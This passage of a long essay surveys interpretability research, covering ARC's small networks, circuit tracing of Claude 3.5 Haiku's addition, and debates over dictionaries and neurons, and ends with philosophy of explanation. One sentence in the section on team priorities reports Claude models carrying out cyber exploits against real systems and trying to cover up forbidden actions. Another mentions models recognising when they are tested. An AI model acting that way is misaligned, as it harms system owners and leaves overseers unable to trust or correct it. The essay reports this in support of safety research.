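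The explanation also showed why the outputs of these pizza networks looked more like those of a clock. The pizza method fails when the two inputs are nearly opposite, yet the outputs showed no sign of this. Yip and colleagues found that most neurons also respond weakly on a second circle, where the numbers are spaced twice as far apart, and that this response favours the right answer in the cases where the pizza method fails.

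Yip and colleagues tested how much they had understood by trying to find a short proof of a limit on the error, as Gross and colleagues had done for the largest-number networks. The limits they proved were between 48% and 70% of the size of the correct result. Any limit under 100% shows some understanding, but these were more than ten times the actual error. The rectangles overlap in some places and leave gaps in others, so the resulting errors partly cancel, but nobody knew how to calculate the cancellation with little computation.

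The account also fits some networks better than others. Yip and colleagues trained 151 networks that differed only in their random starting points and training examples. In 100 of them, every neuron used the same main circle for its input and its output, and another 27 had fewer than ten exceptions. The remaining 24 had ten or more.

*The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that networks trained on modular multiplication appeared to use every possible frequency at once because researchers had analyzed them with the numbers in their usual order. That order suits addition, but for multiplication the numbers should be arranged by their exponents. The earlier analysis had suggested an algorithm much harder to interpret than the one for addition.

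Suppose the fixed number is 5. When divided by 5, the successive powers of 2, starting with 2⁰, leave remainders of 1, 2, 4 and 3, and then the remainders repeat. To multiply 4 by 3, we can add their exponents, 2 and 3, to get 5. Because the remainders repeat every four steps, an exponent of 5 is equivalent to an exponent of 1, so the answer is 2¹, or 2. Ordinary multiplication gives the same result, since 12 divided by 5 leaves 2. Putting the numbers in this order doesn't change the network, but it reduces the many frequencies to a few and shows that the network multiplies by adding on a circle.

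### Ten weights

Mathematicians already understand modular addition well, and it has few enough possible inputs to test them all. *AlgZoo*, a collection of small trained networks that ARC released in January 2026, includes tasks without these advantages. Its networks have between 8 and 1,408 weights. ARC has spent most of its effort on a family of networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a list. The numbers are drawn at random from a bell curve centred on zero, so they can take any value and nobody can check every list.

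These are recurrent networks, which read a list one number at a time and update a set of hidden neurons after each number. At the end, they score every position in the list. ARC describes three of them in detail.

| Weights | Hidden neurons | Length of list | Accuracy | Accuracy of ARC's hand-built version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 2 | about 99.99% | 100% |
| 32 | 4 | 3 | 98.5% | 99.99% |
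| 432 | 16 | 10 | 95.3% | 99% (with 22 neurons) |

In a list of two numbers, the second-largest is the smaller one. The hand-built network, whose weights are all 1 or −1, can find it with two neurons that output zero in place of any negative value. If the first number is x and the second is y, then after reading x, one neuron holds x if x is positive and the other holds −x if x is negative. When y arrives, the first neuron changes to y − x and the second to x − y, with any negative result replaced by zero. The first neuron raises the score of position one, and the second raises the score of position two. If x is 3 and y is 5, the neurons end up at 2 and 0, and the network correctly picks the 3.

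The trained network has weights with the same signs, but their sizes are not exactly 1. As a result, each neuron switches on slightly too early, and both are active when x and y are close together.

Each possible input can be plotted as a point (x, y) on a plane, which divides into six wedges that meet at the origin. Within each wedge, the score for position two minus the score for position one is ax − by, where a and b are positive. In four of the wedges, only one neuron is active, and the signs and rough sizes of the weights guarantee the right answer. The other two wedges contain the line x = y, and there the network is always right only if a and b are equal. In the trained network, they differ by about 1 part in 2,048.

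The error rate follows from this. The correct answer changes at the diagonal, but the network's answer changes at a line whose slope is off by 1/2,048. Near 45°, a small change in slope turns a line by half as many radians, so the two lines are 1/4,096 radians apart. The network is wrong on inputs that fall between them, in two thin slivers on opposite sides of the origin that together span 1/2,048 radians. Inputs are equally likely to lie in any direction, and a full turn is 2π radians, so the network should be wrong about once in 2π × 2,048 inputs, or roughly once in 13,000.

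The deduced error rate is very close to the one ARC measured. Deducing it takes a handful of operations, whereas estimating it with similar precision by running the network on random inputs would take tens of thousands.

ARC also worked out how much surprise the explanation leaves, using the accounting described earlier:

- The signs of the 10 weights, and whether each of the 4 weights between the hidden neurons is larger or smaller than 1, make 14 bits.
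- Whether a or b is larger in each of the four wedges with one active neuron makes 4 bits.
- The near-equality of a and b in the two remaining wedges, at 11 bits each, makes 22 bits.

The total is 40 bits. The middle item is arguably redundant, because in those wedges the ratio of a to b is the size of one of the four weights already compared with 1. Removing it would lower the total to 36, which makes little difference. It matters more whether training had to do about that much selecting. ARC thinks it plausible that it did, because a good network needs a and b to be almost equal, but this is a judgement rather than a measurement. Even so, it is hard to think of anything about this network's success that the account leaves out.

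### From 32 weights to 432

Checking the wedges one by one works only for very small networks. The number of such regions grows exponentially with a network's depth, and a recurrent network gets deeper with every number in its input. The surprise of checking them all would soon exceed the number of bits needed to store the weights.

ARC shortened the work for the 32-weight network by using approximate symmetries, which let one calculation cover several regions. It produced two estimates of the network's accuracy, using different symmetries and different amounts of computation. Both did roughly as well as random sampling with the same amount of computation. ARC believes it more or less fully understands this network, but is less sure of this than it is for the smaller one.

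The 432-weight network has too many regions for this approach, so ARC looked for features instead. Two of the 16 neurons, neurons 2 and 4, take almost no input from the others and together track the largest number so far. At each step, neuron 2 becomes the sum of the two neurons' previous values, and neuron 4 becomes the amount by which the new number exceeds that sum, or zero if it does not. If the list begins 3, 1, 5, 2, neuron 2 takes the values 0, 3, 3, 5 and neuron 4 takes the values 3, 0, 2, 0. They sum to 3, 3, 5, 5, which is the running maximum.

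Three more neurons build on this pair. Neuron 7 holds the running maximum minus the latest number. Neuron 6 holds nearly the same difference, but its maximum leaves out the number before the latest one, and neuron 1 leaves out the number before that. These leave-one-out maxima are useful for the task because leaving out a number lowers the maximum only if that number was the largest, and the new maximum is then the second-largest number. ARC built a network by hand that calculates all ten leave-one-out maxima for a list of ten numbers, and it is right 99% of the time.

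However, the hand-built network needs 22 neurons and the trained one has 16, so the trained network cannot be using exactly this design. Most of its other 11 neurons are densely connected to one another, and ARC could not match them to parts of the hand-built network. The descriptions of the five neurons are also approximate, with larger errors for the more complicated ones.

Above all, the partial account does not yield a good estimate of the network's accuracy. An ideal method for finding the second-largest number would be right every time, and ARC's hand-built method is right 99% of the time. The network's own accuracy of 95.3% depends on how its approximations go wrong, so neither figure helps to explain it.

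ARC has set a public challenge to predict the accuracy from the weights at least as precisely as random sampling does with the same amount of computation. To rule out lucky guesses, ARC suggests adding noise to the weights and averaging a method's error over many altered versions of the network. Sampling is hard to beat because running the network takes so little computation. One run takes fewer than 3,000 multiplications, so 10,000 runs take about 29 million, which a laptop can do easily, and they usually give the accuracy to within a few tenths of a percentage point. ARC would still regard a method that matched sampling as a major research breakthrough.

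In the comments on ARC's post, readers made some progress on the challenge. One studied neurons 1, 6, 7 and 8 and found that a simple formula accounts for about 99% of the variation in the signals these neurons receive from the hidden layer. The formula uses the largest number so far, the second-largest so far and how long ago the largest appeared. This reader had not examined most of the other neurons and had only partly worked out how the weights produce the pattern.

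Another reader, Martin Keane, set all the inputs except the two largest to zero. The network then made no mistakes, so its errors must come from interference by the other eight numbers. Removing almost any neuron hurt its performance badly. Keane found that the hidden neurons' combined activity follows a spiral as the list goes on, and that the output layer reads a number's position from how far the activity has travelled round the spiral. A smaller adjustment distinguishes lists in which the largest number comes first from those in which the second-largest does.

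This account is much fuller than the one ARC began with, and it covers the neurons that had looked most tangled. But at first Keane had mostly observed these patterns by running the network, whereas a mechanistic estimate requires deducing them from the weights. Keane's later notes move toward this by identifying which neurons are active at each step, which turns the rest of the computation into ordinary matrix multiplication, though with a different matrix for each pair of positions. The notes do not estimate the accuracy.

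No published method appears to have met the challenge as of December 2026. AIcrowd, which runs a white-box estimation contest with the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes methods for trained networks as the ultimate goal and "remarkably hard". The contest starts with untrained networks. ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes a plan for trained networks, which is to detect structure as it forms during training and pass it to the estimation procedure as advice. That would avoid reconstructing the structure from the finished weights.

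### How much the failure proves

ARC considers a full understanding of these small networks practically a prerequisite for a full understanding of language models, because language models can easily find the second-largest number in a list. This is a milder conclusion than saying that explaining a large language model must be hopeless if nobody can explain 432 numbers. Even ARC's claim may be a little too strong. A network with only 16 neurons has little room for a ten-number task, and a larger one might have room for a tidier method, as the hand-built network with 22 neurons does.

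The failure concerns whether people can find an explanation with reasonable effort, and it provides little evidence that no explanation exists. The parts of the network that ARC and its readers have described carry out identifiable steps, and the unexplained part shrank when more people looked at it. Modular addition and multiplication are also reasons not to give up early. In modular addition, the neuron layer looked like a table of outputs until someone thought of it as an integral. The structure in multiplication became clear only after someone reordered the numbers.

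In both precedents, the missing idea came from well-developed mathematics, but there may be no such theory for the 432-weight network. Its mistakes may also be the sum of many small interferences with no common cause. In that case, an account of them could exist but be hardly shorter than the network itself.

Showing that the network resists explanation in principle would require a proof that no argument from its weights, within some stated limit on length or computation, can account for its accuracy. Nobody has proved this, and nobody has proved that such an argument exists. In *Returning to ARC*, ARC's executive director considers it very likely that good explanations exist for what trained networks do, but puts the chance that finding them is not much harder than training the networks below even. The 432-weight network is a reason to worry that explanations will be much harder to find,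 but so far it has very little bearing on whether they exist.

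## Language models: how much of a competence has been traced

ARC's 432-weight network does one thing, while a language model has billions of weights and can add, translate, rhyme and write code. Researchers therefore usually start by studying how the model produced the next word for a single prompt, which is a much smaller task than explaining a competence.

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for tracing a language model's computations. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. Its account of how Haiku adds two-digit numbers is among the most detailed accounts of a competence in a large language model.

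### From neurons to a graph

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its attention layers move information from one token's position to another, and its layers of neurons process the information at each position. Some neurons respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by using a combination of neurons for each concept. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* gives an example with three neurons, in which 1 and 2 firing together might mean "cat", 1 and 3 "chair", and 2 and 3 "bread". A hundred neurons would have 4,950 such pairs.

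To separate the concepts, researchers train a second network, called a sparse dictionary. It rewrites the model's activations as a sum of a few features from a very long list. Its training balances two goals:

training penalty = reconstruction error + λ × activity of the features

A larger λ leaves fewer features active, which makes the result easier to read but less accurate. The best-known kind of dictionary, the sparse autoencoder, reconstructs the activations at one point in the model. Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder, whose features read the input to one layer of neurons and help predict the output of that layer and all later ones. The dictionary can therefore replace the neurons. The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token.

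The dictionary already misses some of the computation. Its reconstruction error was 21.7% for Haiku and 11.5% for a smaller research model with 18 layers. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced the smaller model's neurons with the dictionary, the resulting "replacement model" chose the same next token as the original on half of the test prompts. They excluded prompts that the original got wrong or answered with high confidence, so easy cases did not inflate the figure.

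To study one prompt, the researchers patch the replacement model in two ways. They add back whatever the dictionary got wrong, as "error nodes" that nobody can interpret, and they fix the attention to what it was when the original model read the prompt. The patched model's output then matches the original's exactly, but only because the researchers built it to match. The benefit is that the influence of one feature on another becomes simple multiplication:

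influence of s on t = (activation of s) × (weight from s to t)

The total input to a feature is the sum of these influences. An attribution graph maps them from the prompt's tokens to the output. Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so the researchers prune the graph. Pruning typically removes nine tenths of the nodes and loses a fifth of the behaviour that the graph explains. The researchers then label the remaining features by looking at texts that activate them, and group similar features by hand.

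Fixing the attention can remove the step one wants to explain. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku in which year the Second World War ended and offered three dates. It correctly chose B, 1945. According to the graph, it chose B because a feature was active on the tokens after "B", but the graph did not show how the model had recognised 1945 as the right year. That depended on attention, and such a graph shows what information attention moved but not why.

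The graphs also omit inactive features, and sometimes the important fact is that a feature is off. Haiku has features for being unable to answer a question, and the names of famous people switch them off. Explaining why the model invents an answer may require explaining why these features were inactive.

### How Haiku adds 36 and 59

Given "calc: 36+59=", Haiku answers 95. The graph shows several parallel paths. One path estimates the size of the answer. Features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 lead to a feature for a sum near 92. Another path works out the last digit. Features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activate a feature for that combination, which activates a feature for sums ending in 5. A third path estimates the sum with intermediate precision. Together the paths determine the answer, because 95 is the only number close to 92 that ends in 5. The networks trained on modular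 addition also combined several imprecise clues.

The feature for "6 and 9" works like an entry in the table of one-digit sums that children memorise. Ameisen and colleagues give a neat argument for why the model needs such a step. Suppose a feature receives a contribution f(a) from the first number and g(b) from the second, and is active when their total is positive. The following is true whatever the contributions are:

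[f(1) + g(4)] + [f(2) + g(3)] = [f(1) + g(3)] + [f(2) + g(4)]

A feature that detects a sum of 5 must be active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, so its total input across those two pairs is positive. Its total input across 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 is the same, because they contain the same numbers in the same positions. The feature must therefore also be active for at least one of these pairs, although neither adds up to 5. This means no feature can detect a sum in one step, but it can by using other features that each recognise a few particular pairs.

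Ameisen and colleagues tested the graph on Haiku itself by reversing the sign of one group of features at a time. Reversing the features for "ends in 6" disrupted the last-digit path and left the size estimate mostly intact. The model then answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the last column. Reversing the features for the approximate size of the two numbers disrupted the size estimate but not the last digit. Reversing the "6 and 9" feature spread the model's answers over a range of about five numbers.

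These results are good evidence that the two paths are real and largely separate, but weaker evidence for the details. If reversing "ends in 6" makes the model add 9 to 9, reversing "ends in 9" should make it add 6 to 6 and output 92. The model output 91 instead. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading too much into the exact numbers.

To study addition as a competence rather than a single correct sum, the researchers recorded each feature's activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. This gives a complete description of what each feature responds to within that range. The connections between features followed the same pattern across the range. For example, features for answers ending in 5 receive input from features for "6 and 9", "7 and 8" and so on.

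Haiku also uses these features when it hasn't been asked to add. Lindsey and colleagues found the "6 and 9" feature active in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, at the point where the model had to predict the year of publication. The year before the journal was founded ends in 9, so adding the volume number gives a year ending in 5, and the model predicted 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for "9 and 9", the prediction changed to 1998. How the model detects that such a text calls for addition, and how it selects the numbers to add, is still unexplained.

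### What the model says about its method

Lindsey and colleagues also asked Haiku how it had got 95. Its answer described the method taught in schools, which is to add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, and then add the tens. But the graph for that conversation contained the same parallel paths as before.

Haiku learned to describe addition from texts in which people explain their working, whereas its method of adding developed because it produced correct predictions. Nothing in training forces the description to match the method, so a mismatch does not imply that Haiku was concealing anything. A model's description of its own method is therefore poor evidence about the mechanism, even when it describes a correct way to add.

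Researchers also disagree about how to describe the mechanism. Ameisen and colleagues describe it as a collection of connected rules of thumb. Kantamneni and Tegmark, whose work they discuss, started from how language models represent numbers and found something like the clock algorithm, with separate calculations for different remainders. The two accounts overlap a good deal, since a last digit is the remainder after division by 10. But some features that matter in Haiku, such as one for numbers beginning with 95, do not fit a description in terms of circles. Ameisen and colleagues accept that their features may not be the simplest way to divide up the computation.

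Even this account is far from full by the standards that ARC applies to its small networks. It takes the attention as given, leaves out the error nodes, and doesn't estimate how often Haiku adds correctly. It is still a partial mechanistic explanation that covers a whole range of inputs.

### How often tracing works

Addition is a favourable case. Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successful graphs captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. When they studied how Haiku writes rhyming couplets, they found features for the planned rhyme word before the line began in only about half of the poems. In the other half, Haiku may not have planned, or the dictionary may have lacked the relevant features.

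The figure of a quarter is a share of the prompts the researchers chose, and they judged for themselves which results were "satisfying". It does not measure what fraction of the model or its competences they understand.

In a graph for a representative prompt in the 18-layer model, Ameisen and colleagues could trace 61% of the influence on the output back through features to the words of the prompt. The remaining 39% started at error nodes. For some prompts, much less can be traced. When they gave Haiku a request for malicious software, written with scrambled spelling, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so they could not find out what had triggered the refusal.

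A dictionary can also reproduce the right activations by the wrong steps. To check for this, the researchers made the same small changes in the patched model and in the original, and compared the effects. One layer later, the directions of the effects had a similarity of about 0.8, where 1 would be perfect. The differences grew considerably over later layers, so short stretches of a graph are more reliable than long chains.

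### What the dictionaries miss

The part of a model's activations that dictionaries fail to reconstruct is too predictable to be pure noise, which an explanation could ignore. In *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Riggs and Tegmark (2024) used a simple linear formula to predict about half of this error, and more than 90% of the variation in its size, from the activations. Larger dictionaries also tended to fail on the same passages as smaller ones.

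Some of the remainder probably consists of features that nobody has found yet. Ameisen and colleagues attribute part of their error to dictionaries that are too small to have a feature for every concept the model represents. Larger dictionaries did reduce the error, with diminishing returns, but they can also make general concepts harder to see because they split features more finely. When the researchers collected twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during", they found no feature that was active on all of them, because the dictionary had split "say 'during'" into several narrower features.

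Adding more features of the same kind to a dictionary may not remove all of its error. Engels and colleagues found fewer undiscovered features in the part of the error that their linear formula could not predict. Yet that part accounted for a proportional share of the damage when they replaced the real activations with the dictionary's output. Claflin's *Feature Integration Spaces* proposes that networks use the same activations to store both which features are present and how they combine. Current dictionaries would then capture which features are present but miss much of how they combine. This would explain why a larger dictionary does not remove all the error, but a simpler possibility is that the dictionaries introduce some of it themselves, because they have to represent the activations with only a few active features.

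So the evidence counts against treating the whole remainder as noise. It suggests a mixture of the other explanations but doesn't establish how much each contributes. *The Beauty of Something Grown* quotes a bleaker worry from Chris Olah, a founder of the field, that much of what networks contain may be "effectively unobservable dark matter". These measurements show only that one family of instruments does not capture the remainder, not that it is unobservable.

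### The case for studying neurons directly

This kind of remainder arises only because researchers replace the neurons with something else. Nick Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, now thinks that replacing them was mostly unnecessary. He argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that researchers misread the evidence for superposition. One neuron in InceptionV1 responded to cat faces and to the fronts of cars, which looked like an arbitrary mixture. Cammarata, who had helped make this example famous, looked again and concluded that the neuron detects V-shapes.

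Cammarata estimates that in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, about 90% of neuron "poles" have one main job. A neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and each sign is a pole. Another 7% have two related jobs, and he does not yet understand 2% to 4%. He calls these figures preliminary and notes that they depend on how weak activations are treated and what counts as a single job. Nanda objects that Cammarata's essay counts too much as a single meaning, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026).

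In November, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) followed with more rigorous tests in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sends each token through only a few of its many groups of neurons. Silencing the weakest 92.2% of activations in those groups on each token raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write descriptions of individual neurons. To test a description, they silenced the neuron and replaced its strong activations with values that another model had guessed from the description alone. The guessed values repaired 73% of the damage that the method could have repaired.

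These results are impressive for a recent model, and they make it much less plausible that neurons are hopeless units of analysis. But a 2.9% rise in loss may not be negligible. The table of word statistics accounts for most of Llama's loss, so a small difference in loss can conceal a large difference in ability.

The results also come from one model. A reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needs per token if its loss may rise by 2.9%. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number needed grew about twentyfold because the total number of neurons grew faster than the share fell. An explanation of a single prediction may therefore get longer as models get larger, even if each part gets easier to describe.

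Researchers can also know what each neuron does without knowing how the neurons work together. Nanda's deliberately silly example, in the Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* (2026), is a neuron for pointed objects that takes on a sinister role when it fires together with a representation of socks. In the addition case, the researchers went beyond a list of features by also finding and testing the connections.

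### Networks trained to be explainable

Another way to avoid tangled circuits is to train a model that doesn't develop them. OpenAI researchers tried this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) by forcing almost all of a model's weights to be zero throughout training, so that each neuron could have only a few connections. They then chose simple tasks in Python code and, for each task, removed the parts of the model it did not need.

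One task is to close a quoted string in Python with the same type of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. In the sparse model, one neuron detects quotation marks of either type, and another distinguishes single from double. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type. The researchers could write down this whole circuit. It still did the task when they removed the rest of the model, and the model failed at it when they removed the circuit.

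Sparse models had circuits about 16 times smaller than those in normal models with the same loss on ordinary text. For a model of a given size, making the weights sparser makes the circuits simpler but the predictions worse. Larger models improve this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues had not managed to keep the circuits simple beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. Matching the ability of a normal model with a sparse one takes 100 to 1,000 times as much computation.

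The sparse models show that training can produce competences with short, readable mechanisms, but a normal model may close its quotation marks differently. Gao and colleagues also trained sparse models linked to existing normal models, hoping to explain the normal ones, but those results were preliminary.

### Partial or complete understanding

Given results like these, researchers disagree about what to aim for. Nanda's team at Google DeepMind has turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to more practical work. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), he and seven colleagues say they now choose safety problems where their skills give them an advantage. One influence on Nanda was Anthropic's study of whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognises that it is being tested. Such a study can be useful without explaining how the model does anything else.

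Disappointment with dictionaries made this position more attractive. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* recounts that different teams' dictionaries for the same model did not match, that features that had seemed crisp turned out to be vague, and that simpler methods generally did as well at practical tasks such as detecting lies. But Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (June 2026) still describes sparse autoencoders, which learn such dictionaries, as valuable and presents a new version.

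Anthropic's priorities have moved in the same direction as Google DeepMind's. Lindsey writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026) that the Anthropic team's main aim used to be a full understanding of the mechanisms of neural networks. Over the past year it has turned to work that should help with safety within about 18 months, and to describing models at other levels of abstraction. Lindsey's reasons mostly concern urgency, not doubts about whether full explanations exist. Researchers need to find out why Claude models have carried out cyber exploits against real systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Recent models can also solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading what they write may reveal less.

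Partial understanding of a model may leave out the part that matters. In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues acknowledged that finding nothing wrong with a model would be only modest evidence of safety, because their method could easily have missed the problem. A pragmatist can reply that modest evidence is worth having now, and that several imperfect methods may catch problems that one of them misses.

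Others still seek complete explanations. In *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) want every component of a model to have a description from which one can reconstruct what the component does, to within a chosen tolerance. They prefer the shortest explanation that meets this standard. They concede that interpretations are partial in practice and that current methods only approximate faithfulness, but they treat both as problems to solve.

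Cammarata goes further and suggests that understanding a whole network may be easier than understanding only the parts people care about. Each neuron that researchers explain limits what its neighbours could be doing, as each word in a crossword limits the words that cross it. Researchers who look only for "deception" lack these constraints and may not even know which neurons to examine. If Cammarata is right, explanations should come faster as more of a network is understood. This is still a hope, and he calls near-term success highly speculative.

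## Is the demand for explanation a working rule or a claim about reality?

When Cammarata sets out to understand a whole network, or ARC's readers go back to the same 16 neurons, they act as if there is an explanation to find. People who insist that there must be one may be making a claim about reality, that everything has an explanation whether or not anyone finds it. They may instead be following a working rule to keep looking without assuming anything about the result. Or they may be generalising from experience, because explanations have usually turned up before. If researchers never explained some competence, their failure would mean something different in each case.

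### A claim about reality

The claim about reality is the principle of sufficient reason, which says that everything that is true or that happens has a reason. Its best-known defender is Gottfried Leibniz, the 17th-century philosopher and mathematician. People often cannot see a reason for what happens to them. Leibniz replied, according to the mathematician Gregory Chaitin in *Irreducible Complexity in Pure Mathematics*, that the chain of reasons may be too long and subtle for us but God can see it.

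In *PSR* (2010), the philosopher Michael Della Rocca defended the principle of sufficient reason. He starts with a kind of argument that nearly everyone accepts, which rules something out because it would have no explanation. Archimedes, for example, reasoned that a balance with equal weights at equal distances stays level, because there is no reason for one side to sink rather than the other. Della Rocca asks why we should not reason the same way about everything, including why things exist at all. Anyone who accepts the argument about the balance but not the general principle has to draw a line between cases where this reasoning works and cases where it doesn't. If they have no reason for drawing it there, they are relying on a brute fact (a fact with no further explanation) to defend the existence of brute facts.

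This challenge is clever, but it has a fairly simple reply. We may trust the argument about the balance because we have a lot of experience with balances and similar things, not because we think brute facts are impossible. Experience could then support this kind of argument in some areas and not others.

A more common objection is that the principle would make everything necessary. Peter van Inwagen considers all the truths that could have been false, taken together. If their explanation could also have been false, it is one of them and has to explain itself. If it could not have been false, neither could anything it guarantees. This matters less for neural networks, because once the weights are fixed, a network's output for a given input is a mathematical fact that could not have been different.

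A permanently unexplained competence would not refute the principle of sufficient reason, because an explanation might exist that nobody could find. The forward pass is already a sufficient reason for every output of a network, and the principle does not require a more illuminating one. Someone could therefore accept the principle and still think that some competences have no explanation in terms of parts and identifiable steps.

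### A working rule

Immanuel Kant, in the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), distinguished constitutive principles, which describe what things are like, from regulative principles, which guide inquiry. He thought we should treat the complete series of explanations as a task, not as something that already exists. In his view, whenever we find the condition that explains something, we should look for what explains that condition, and never regard a stopping point as final. Kant mentions chemists who had sorted all salts into two kinds, acid and alkaline, and then looked for a single material behind both, with no guarantee that there was one.

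A working rule cannot be false, so a competence that is never explained would not disprove it. At most, such a competence might mean that following the rule had been a poor use of time. Nanda's team at Google DeepMind changed direction for roughly this reason, but did not conclude that full explanations do not exist.

But it is hard to follow the rule for long without believing something about the world. Kant thought that looking for unity in nature made little sense without supposing that nature had some. Few people would spend months on a small network if they thought it equally likely that there was nothing to find. They need some reason for optimism, and relying on past success assumes less than relying on a principle about all of reality.

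### Coincidences and their reasons

In *What Makes Mathematicians Believe Unproved Mathematical Statements?* (2023), the mathematician Timothy Gowers asks why mathematicians are so confident about some unproved statements. Much of his answer rests on what he calls the no-coincidence principle: when an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. He thinks a great deal of mathematical experience supports the principle, but he offers no deeper justification and finds it rather mysterious that it should be true.

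One of Gowers's examples is pi. A number is normal if every string of digits appears in its decimal expansion as often as it would in random digits, so that a tenth of the digits are 7s and the string 137 begins at one position in a thousand. When Gowers wrote, nobody had proved that pi is normal, or even ruled out that its digits are all 0s and 1s from some point on.

Gowers is nevertheless almost certain that pi is normal. He argues that if the digits had a bias, there would have to be a reason for it, and that nearly all the reasons he can imagine would produce a bias that showed up within the first million digits. People had computed 62.8 trillion digits without seeing one. He thinks that reasons for a bias that would appear only after that many digits are very rare, and infers that probably none applies to pi.

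The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Explanation-Gödel and Plausibility-Gödel*, counts the normality of pi among the unproved statements that have a convincing explanation. It is debatable whether the case for it explains why pi is normal or only argues that it is. Ernest Davis objected in the comments that the case is "not exactly an explanation". Aaronson replied that explaining something often means going through the known reasons it might be false and checking that none applies. This is a thin kind of explanation, but it may be the only kind available when nothing special is going on. The errors of ARC's 432-weight network could be like this if they have no common cause.

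The other example is a coincidence that really happens:

e^(π√163) = 262,537,412,640,768,743.99999999999925…

Nothing about the left-hand side suggests a whole number. If we picked numbers at random, fewer than two in a trillion would be this close to one. But there is a reason. Number theorists can write this number as a series that begins

640,320³ + 744 − 0.00000000000075…

and the remaining terms are far smaller. The first two terms are whole numbers, and the third is the gap. The series behaves this way because 163 has a special property, which only nine whole numbers share. The next largest of the nine is 67, and e^(π√67) is also very close to a whole number, with a gap of about 1.3 millionths. A reason that covers several cases and predicts the size of the gap is much better than a remark that such things sometimes happen.

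Gowers points out that someone who had never heard of this theory would have been sensible to bet against e^(π√163) being so close to a whole number, and would have lost. Whether something looks like a coincidence depends on what one knows. For example, (1 + √2)³⁰ is within four trillionths of a whole number. This is less surprising once we notice that (1 + √2)³⁰ + (1 − √2)³⁰ is exactly a whole number, because the square roots cancel. Since 1 − √2 is about −0.41, its 30th power is almost zero.

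Gowers maintains that the argument about pi holds even though these examples show that strange reasons exist. The nines in e^(π√163) continue for a while and then stop, whereas a bias in pi would have to start only after trillions of digits. It is much harder to imagine a reason for a pattern that starts so late.

### Which coincidences count

Unlikely things happen in mathematics all the time. The six digits of pi starting at the 20th decimal place are 626433. The chance of getting these digits at random is one in a million, but nobody thinks they need an explanation. If they had been 000000, we would have been surprised.

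Gowers therefore restricts his principle to events that are both very unlikely and simple to describe. Even then, the need for an explanation is a matter of degree. For example, six 9s in a row appear within the first 800 digits of pi. The chance of any digit appearing six times in a row so early is a bit under 1%, which Gowers finds surprising, but not surprising enough to demand an explanation.

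He also requires the statement itself to be natural, which roughly means it should not depend on arbitrary constants. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. It appears to be still open as of December 2026, though computers have checked it up to 4 × 10¹⁸. Gowers invents a rival conjecture that is the same except that powers of 2^1,000,000,000 are never the sum of two primes. Every check that supports Goldbach's conjecture also fits the rival, because nobody has checked numbers that large. But the rival is false if the primes keep their usual distribution, whereas Goldbach's conjecture is false only if they are distributed in some unexpected way that misses an even number.

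What seems natural can change as people learn more. If we put points on a circle and join every pair with a straight line, the lines divide the circle into 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 regions for one to five points. Doubling seems the natural pattern for these numbers, but six points give 31 regions if no three lines cross at the same point inside the circle. A short argument shows that the number of regions cannot grow as fast as doubling requires, and a less obvious formula then becomes the natural one. Similarly, the frequencies in the networks that multiply seemed to have no pattern until someone put the numbers in a better order.

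This restriction makes it doubtful whether the principle applies to learned competences at all. The statement that a network with 432 particular weights finds the second-largest number 95.3% of the time contains 432 arbitrary constants, so it is very unnatural. One could reply that the task is simple to describe and that random weights would almost never perform it so well, which does look like an outrageous coincidence. The obvious reason for it is that training searched for weights that perform the task. The principle could therefore be true of every competence even if none of them had a mechanistic explanation. The formal conjecture that ARC researchers have built on the principle avoids this problem by requiring a reason that can be checked against the computation itself.

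### Truths that may have no reason or no proof

Chaitin thinks that some mathematical facts are true for no reason. His examples come from a number he calls omega. Suppose we write a computer program by tossing a coin for each bit. Omega is the probability that the program eventually stops instead of running forever. A particular program of N bits comes up with probability 1/2^N, so omega is the sum of 1/2^N over all the programs that stop. If only two programs stopped, one with 2 bits and one with 3, omega would be 1/4 + 1/8, or 0.011 in binary. (For the sum to work, no program can be the beginning of another.)

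Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell which programs stop. But anyone who knew the first N bits of omega could tell which programs of up to N bits stop. They could run all programs side by side and, whenever a program of k bits stopped, add 1/2^k to a total. Once the total reached the number given by the first N bits of omega, any program of up to N bits that had not yet stopped would never stop, because stopping would add at least 1/2^N and push the total above omega.

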